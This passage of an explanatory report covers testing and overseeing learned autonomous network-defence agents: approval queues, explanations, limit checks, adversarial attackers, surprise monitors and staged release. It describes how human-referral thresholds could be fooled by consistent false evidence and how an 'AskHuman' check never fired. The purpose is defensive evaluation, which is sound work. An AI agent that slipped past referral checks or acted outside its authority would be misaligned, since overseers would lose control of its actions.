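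Other research suggests that people often leave AI errors uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen should therefore make rejecting a proposal as easy as accepting it, with no compulsory form.

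Experts may be less likely to over-rely on AI when doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without, but the evidence was much weaker where experts performed tasks from their real jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. After adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI, the academy group's odds of following wrong advice were about 39 per cent of the public's. Neither paper concerns network defence.

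Even a fairly careful approver may not keep the example firm within its monthly limit on lost user-hours. If the agent wrongly proposes isolating the file server ten times a month and the administrator approves two of those proposals, the firm loses 40 user-hours, four times the limit.

Few studies have directly tested people working with autonomous defenders. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that gave a prototype to three of six teams, chosen at random, and recorded system uptime and the teams' own reports. The abstract identifies improvements for the prototype but states no measured benefit, and with three teams in each group, the trial could have detected only a very large one. No published trial seems to have compared human approval, a veto period and full autonomy for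 the same agent.

### When approvers have too many requests

Approval slows down long before the approver runs out of time. If requests arrive at random and the administrator can handle an average of $\mu$ an hour, a standard queueing model gives the average time to a decision as

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per hour. An administrator who needs five minutes per request can handle 12 an hour. With 6 requests an hour, a decision takes 10 minutes on average. With 10 it takes 30 minutes, longer than the average intruder needs to spread. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing.

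An attacker could therefore triple the delay by triggering four extra requests an hour. Ordinary growth in alerts has the same effect. CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its August *Threat Hunting Report* that, among the leads its analysts investigate, those triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people.

When administrators have more requests than they can review, an approval gate blocks useful responses and a veto period lets mistakes through. The firm can reduce the load by combining requests about the same incident, and it can prioritise requests where delay would do the most harm. Approvals should also expire. If the administrator approves an isolation an hour after the agent proposed it, the agent should check that the reason still applies before acting.

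### Explanations and displays

Banstola and colleagues found that analysts accepted evidence more readily when they could check it quickly. At first the agent summarised its lookups in text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about nine weeks. The analysts had also had more time to get used to the tool, so the screenshots may not account for the whole increase.

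*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation about an alert. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged four simulated alerts with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
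| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Novices tended to trust fluent written reasons too much. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any of the explanations was better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security software company Palo Alto Networks, recommends larger field studies. The times suggest that most of the firm's 10-minute approval delay is spent reaching the administrator rather than making the decision, although real incidents may take longer to judge.

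Extra information does not always help. In *Bounded Reasoning*, the 40 people who saw forecasts of the attacker's moves did not protect reliably more data than the 40 who saw none. The experiment could detect only fairly large differences, and participants chose which version to join.

Displays for learned defenders have had even less testing. CybORGView, by Tholl and colleagues, charts the actions an agent takes in each episode, which would quickly reveal an agent that constantly restores machines. It covers only finished training runs, so it cannot help someone supervise a live agent.

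Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, reports from UK defence research that following an agent step by step requires a different design from reviewing an incident afterwards. The firm's administrator might need a single screen showing the proposed action, the evidence and the number of people it would disconnect, while an auditor would need the full history. Revell also advises evaluators to judge an explanation separately from the agent's performance, because an agent can explain a bad decision clearly.

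Zhang and colleagues' C-MADF shows the operator the competing actions, the evidence for and against them, and their projected operational costs. It also combines measures of clarity, completeness and confidence into a score that determines whether a person must decide. In one example the score is 0.82, above the threshold, so the system proceeds without asking the operator. An attacker who feeds it consistent false evidence might also produce a high score. Builders should therefore test such a threshold with deceptive data and count how often the system refers a decision to a person. If the threshold is badly set, that may never happen, as was the case with Silva's "AskHuman" check.

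## Testing whether the limits hold

A safeguard can be part of a design and still do nothing, as Silva's "AskHuman" check showed. The example firm therefore needs to try to break its limits, and to compare the whole defender with cheaper ones. It could work in this order, which leaves the slowest and riskiest tests until last:

1. Compare the agent with doing nothing, acting at random and following the best available hand-written rules.
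2. Repeat the training many times, and test the chosen policy on new scenarios.
3. Count the harm to users directly, and check that each limit blocks what it should.
4. Estimate how often rare failures happen, and examine the worst episodes.
5. Change the network and the attacker, and let some attackers learn.
6. Release the agent in stages.

### Common faults in published tests

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to security. They checked each paper for 11 pitfalls and found at least two in every paper, with an average of 5.8.

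| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the policy had stopped changing when training ended | 42% | 29% |
| Training settings missing | 32% | 36% |
| No analysis of how results vary between training runs | 58% | 9% |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 30% | 30% |
| Decision problem not fully described | 6% | 53% |
| Changing attackers or networks ignored | 35% | 20% |
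| Gains from the set-up not separated from gains from learning | 23% | 27% |
| No good case for using reinforcement learning | 12% | 32% |
| Test environment too simple | 18% | 23% |
| Decision problem does not match the security task | 26% | 9% |
| Assumptions that cannot hold in deployment | 15% | 14% |

The average of 5.8 per paper includes partial cases, and counting only full ones gives about three. Two reviewers judged each paper and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous, so they may have missed some faults. Only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence, and the review excludes systems with several learning agents, which rules out most work on CAGE 4.

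### Beating simple defenders

Any constrained agent should perform at least as well as one that does nothing, as Silva's results showed. McFadden and colleagues also recommend testing a policy that acts at random, because the available actions may produce much of the benefit even without a learned way of choosing among them. In their experiment on disguising malware, random changes achieved a large part of what the trained policies did.

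Good hand-written rules are a much harder test for learned policies. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, designed the CAGE 4 challenge to find out how well teams of learning agents can protect an enterprise network. According to the published results that Silva quotes, the best hand-written entry scored −113, higher than the best learned entry's −193.

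Silva attributes the difference to operational knowledge in the rules. The rules handled invalid actions correctly, filtered out unimportant events, opened and closed traffic between zones to suit each phase of the mission, and removed malware and restored machines selectively. The learned agents had to learn all of this from the reward and did not do so reliably.

The 80-point gap between the rules and the learned agents is unlikely to be due to luck in the test episodes. Over 100 episodes, the published spread is 35 points for the rules and 84 for the learned agents. If these are standard deviations, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points. But Restore penalties account for about 77 points of the learned entry's loss, so the agents could close much of the gap by using Restore less often, without stopping any more attacks.

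Rule-based agents do not always outperform learned ones. In CAGE 2, which has a smaller network and a single defender, Kiely and colleagues found that hierarchical learned agents were the most capable of the four types submitted, one of which used no deep reinforcement learning. In the AICA Challenge, another competition for defence agents, only one team submitted a machine-learning agent that finished at least three scenarios with a score comparable to the hand-written agent's. That team built its entry on top of the hand-written agent and used language models to make the decisions.

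The quality of the rules matters as much as whether an agent beats them. Silva's hand-written rule restored machines after one type of alert and blocked traffic after another. It did worse than doing nothing, so an agent that beats it may still be useless. The example firm should ask an experienced analyst to write rules that use the same alerts and actions as the agent.

### Repeating the training

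McFadden and colleagues trained four groups of 20 agents in MiniCAGE, changing one training setting at a time. After 2.5 million steps, the groups performed very differently, and two were still improving. The researchers recommend at least five training runs for any published result, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

The same settings can also produce very different agents. Rice and colleagues corrected faults in KEEP's training program, then trained KEEP three times for the full 2,000 updates. The average scores ranged from −190 to −317, compared with −191 for the published policy. A firm that trained an agent once with the published settings could therefore get one that loses two-thirds more than the published policy.

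A few good runs are weak evidence of how often training produces a bad agent. The table shows how high the true share of bad runs could still be, at 95 per cent confidence, when every run so far has been good.

| Training runs, all good | Highest plausible share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

The firm will deploy only one of these policies and can reasonably choose the one that scores best, but the top score in a comparison is usually due partly to luck. Rice and colleagues ran the same H-MARL policy six times against their harsher attacker and found that the run they had been using for comparisons was the best of the six, 40 points above the average. The firm should choose a policy on one set of scenarios and measure it on another.

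Small differences between agents may also be noise. Two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 scenarios differed by as much as 15 points, so a limit that appears to lower the score by 10 points may have had no effect. Running the agent several times each with and without the limit, on the same scenarios, would help to show whether it did.

### Counting harm and checking each limit

The firm should measure three things separately from the reward: the user-hours lost to mistaken responses, the share of attacks that reach the file server and the number of requests to the administrator. Some test runs should have normal users and no attacker. If the agent loses 14 user-hours a month in those runs, it exceeds the firm's limit of 10, however well it handles attacks.

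Testing whether the limits hold requires a record of every machine's true state, every action the agent ordered, and whether each action ran. CAGE 4's own evaluation script does not save the true state, so Rice and colleagues had to build a recorder. With it, they found that 45.6 per cent of KEEP's Restores were correct by KEEP's own criterion, compared with 65.2 per cent for a hand-written rule. If that rate applies to the 77 Restores KEEP makes in an ordinary episode, about 42 of them would be incorrect.

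Such percentages depend on whether a "correct" Restore means that an intruder really was on the machine or that the evidence at the time justified the action. The true state is better for measuring harm to users, because someone with a healthy laptop loses the same three hours however convincing the alert was, but the agent's decisions are better judged by the evidence it had.

To test the limits, the firm can replace the learned policy with a short program that repeatedly attempts forbidden actions. The program might try to shut down the login server, isolate a third laptop while two are already offline, or restore the file server without approval. None of these actions should run. The firm should repeat the test with the mask file missing, and again after restarting the software halfway through the month, in case a restart resets the budget counter. These tests take minutes, and the results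 don't depend on what the policy learned.

Operators' commands need testing too. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor program to CAGE 4. The program had access to the identities of compromised machines and ordered the agents to restore them. When it sent orders immediately, the agents carried out only 60.5 per cent of them with KEEP and 35.8 per cent with H-MARL Expert, mainly because the simulator discards orders to busy agents. When it waited until an agent was free, about 99 per cent were carried out.

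The discarded orders had also wrongly made H-MARL look much harder to direct than KEEP. When the supervisor gave orders immediately, it recovered 49 per cent of the extra loss that a harsher attacker caused to KEEP, but only 14 per cent for H-MARL. Once it waited, it recovered 67 per cent for KEEP and 59 per cent for H-MARL. When the firm tests its stop command, it should count the commands that take effect rather than those staff send.

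### Estimating rare failures

Silva's most compliant agent, C-MAPPO-GAT, exceeded its downtime budget in two of 600 episodes, or 0.33 per cent. The true rate could be considerably higher or lower. The upper end of a 95 per cent interval is the rate $p$ at which 600 episodes would contain two violations or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{600}{k} p^k (1-p)^{600-k} = 0.025$$

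The upper end of the range is about 1.2 per cent. The lower end, about 0.04 per cent, is the rate at which two or more violations would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. With five-second steps, an agent working around the clock would complete about 35 episodes a day, so it would exceed its budget about once in ten weeks at the lower rate and every two or three days at the upper rate.

This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, which is doubtful because they came from three training runs of 200 episodes each. Episodes in the same run share a policy as it develops, so a flaw in that policy can affect many of them. A standard correction for $n$ episodes in groups of $m$ is

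$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between episodes in the same group. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the 600 episodes to the equivalent of about 200, and the upper limit rises to about 2.5 per cent. Silva describes the result as strong evidence of compliance in this benchmark, not as a guarantee for deployment.

Software faults can reduce the number of independent episodes much further. Rice and colleagues found that when KEEP's evaluation script runs 12 episodes in parallel, it repeats at most 12 scenarios, however many episodes the tester requests. If the tester also sets a random seed, it repeats a single scenario. They know of no published score that came from this mode, but a firm that used it to search for rare failures could run thousands of episodes and test at most 12 scenarios.

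To show with 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in fewer than one episode in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 independent episodes with no violations. A simulator can run that many, but the result applies only to the simulated network and attacker.

### Examining the worst episodes

The firm should run at least 1,000 test episodes, so that the average over the worst 5 per cent is based on at least 50. Fifty episodes are also enough for an analyst to look for a common cause. The worst episodes for security may differ from the worst for disruption, so the firm should list them separately.

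An episode can go badly because the scenario was hard or because the policy's random choices were unlucky. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same scenarios with different random choices. The standard deviation of the results was 36.5 points in the median scenario and 335 in the most variable one. The firm can do the same with each of its worst scenarios. If the agent fails in 18 of 20 repeats, it has a weakness that more training on similar scenarios might correct. If it fails in one of 20, the policy occasionally makes a very damaging choice, which a mask or an approval requirement might prevent.

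### Changing the network and the attacker

An agent may depend on features of its simulator that nobody meant to be important. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE with the defender moving before the attacker in each step. These agents scored −17.2 in that order but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The scores of agents trained with the attacker moving first fell much less when the order was reversed, from −15.8 to −21.0.

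When the order of moves varied in the test, agents trained with the attacker always moving first scored −18.3, better than the −24.6 scored by agents trained with a random order. Always having to respond to an attack that has already happened may teach a more cautious policy, though the study did not test this explanation.

They also tested agents against an attacker missing from their training, using the direct B-line and the more thorough Meander.

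| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

Agents trained against both attackers had almost the same overall average as those trained only against B-line, and the confidence intervals overlap. Their worst result was better, a loss of 79 points instead of 104, but they lost twice as many points against B-line. A firm that does not know which kind of attacker to expect should compare the worst results, since the overall average does not show this difference.

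Changes to the network can do similar damage. *Beyond CAGE* found that even small ones, such as listing the machines in a different order, can make a learned defender much worse. The example firm could test its agent with five extra laptops, a second file server, a backup that runs at noon and a monitoring tool that stops sending alerts for an hour. The last test is especially useful for checking limits, because some masks and shields depend on alerts.

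### Attackers who study the defender

Fixed attackers test whether an agent can stop the attacks it trained on. A real intruder can look for its weaknesses. Palmer and colleagues list reducing this exploitability among the three main open problems for learned defenders. If $D(\pi, \mu)$ is the damage that attacker $\mu$ does against defender $\pi$, and $\mu_0$ is the standard attacker, one way to measure it is

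$$E(\pi) = \max_{\mu} D(\pi, \mu) - D(\pi, \mu_0)$$

Testers cannot try every possible attacker, so the worst one they find gives only a lower bound on $E$. A weak search can make a defender look much safer than it is.

Potteiger and colleagues tested the winning CAGE 2 entry, which the challenge's two fixed attackers never defeated. An attacker that learned from the challenge's own reward disrupted the operational server in 3 per cent of steps. Another attacker, with the same capabilities and on the same network, received better feedback on its progress and disrupted the server in 66 per cent of steps. A firm that stopped testing after the first learning attacker would have concluded that the defender was nearly secure.

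KEEP resisted every attacker in the original CAGE 2 network. After the attackers gained new capabilities, the strongest disrupted the server in 43 to 73 per cent of steps, depending on the capabilities gained. Retraining KEEP against learned attackers reduced this to 8 per cent in one case and zero in the others. Its losses against the original attackers rose from 15–17 points to 18–25.

The published results test the retrained defender against learned attackers that were trained against the old one. A new attacker trained against the retrained defender might find other weaknesses, so the builder should alternate between training new attackers and retraining the defender until new attackers stop making progress. Each round should also include the older attackers, in case the defender can no longer stop them.

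Most such tests reward the attacker for breaking in, but Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker may instead try to make the defender overreact. In a simulator, the firm can test for this by rewarding the attacker for user-hours lost to the defender's own responses. Suppose the attacker triggers false alerts that keep two laptops isolated throughout a ten-hour working day. The agent never exceeds its cap of two laptops at once, but staff lose 20 user-hours, twice the monthly limit.

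If the firm also enforces the monthly limit, the same false alerts use it up in five hours. The agent then cannot isolate anything until the next month, and a real intruder could move freely. The firm should therefore start some test episodes with the limit already reached and measure how many attacks succeed. If the number rises sharply, the agent needs a fallback, such as sending every further request to the administrator.

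### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A deployed agent will eventually meet a situation that the tests did not cover, however varied they were. The policy's confidence is an unreliable sign of this, because a neural network can give one action a probability of 99 per cent in a situation unlike any in its training.

A separate monitor can instead measure how surprising recent events are. A simple version learns to predict the next set of alerts from the previous set and the agent's last action. It calculates surprise as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the alerts that appeared, and raises an alarm when the average surprise over the last hour passes a threshold. If 1 in 100 normal readings exceeds the threshold, the monitor would raise about one false alarm a day for an agent that makes 120 decisions a day. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about one every eight working days, but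 would be slower to detect a real change.

The firm can test the monitor by switching the simulated attacker or the network layout halfway through an episode. It should record how long the alarm takes and how much harm the agent does in the meantime, because an alarm after two hours is little use if the agent has already isolated the file server.

The builder must then decide what happens after an alarm. One option is to switch to another learned policy, as in the behaviour-tree studies that Potteiger and colleagues cite, including Samaddar and colleagues (2025). This works only if one of the stored policies suits the new conditions.

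Silva's design falls back to doing nothing, which prevents further disruption but leaves the intruder in place. A short set of hand-written rules is usually a better fallback. Under such rules, the firm's system might isolate a laptop only when two monitoring tools flag it, and call the administrator about everything else.

An intruder might create unusual conditions to force a switch to the fallback rules, so those rules need to pass the same tests as the agent. The administrator, not the monitor, should decide when to return to the learned policy, because otherwise the defence could keep switching back and forth.

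### Releasing the agent in stages

None of these tests uses the firm's real staff and machines. A staged release adds them gradually, so that a fault missed in the simulator does limited damage.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the firm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Record the actions it would have taken | Healthy machines it would have isolated |
| Advising | Send proposals to the administrator | Proposals rejected, and time needed to review them |
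| Acting on five low-risk laptops | Isolate those laptops without asking | Commands that fail, and user-hours actually lost |
| Acting on all laptops | Isolate up to two at a time | The same, against the monthly limit |

During the observing stage, an alert may persist because nobody acts on the agent's proposal, and the agent may then propose the same isolation every five minutes. The firm should count these repeats as one proposal. This stage also can't show what the agent would do after a response had changed the network.

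Suppose the agent would have isolated 12 healthy laptops in the first month, causing a loss of 6 user-hours. That is within the limit of 10, but if mistakes occur independently, the true average could be anywhere from about 6 to 21 laptops a month, or 3 to 10.5 user-hours, so it could still exceed the limit. If the agent would have isolated another 12 in the second month, the upper estimate falls to about 9 user-hours a month and the firm can move to the next stage.

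A real intrusion is unlikely in those two months, so the firm would learn little about protection from observation alone. It could hire testers to carry out authorised attacks on a spare laptop during each stage, without telling the administrator when.

The stage with five laptops mainly tests whether the agent's commands work on real machines and how quickly staff can reverse them. Five laptops are too few to measure the error rate. An agent that would make 12 mistakes a month across all 40 laptops would average 1.5 on five, with a 22 per cent chance of making none in a given month.

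Before each stage begins, the firm should write down the conditions for moving the agent back to an earlier stage or stopping it, while nobody has a reason to excuse a bad result. For example, the agent could return to advising if 5 user-hours are lost in a week, and be stopped altogether if it takes any action outside its authority. A retrained policy should start again at the observing stage, and so should the existing policy after a major change to the network, such as moving the shared files to a new server.
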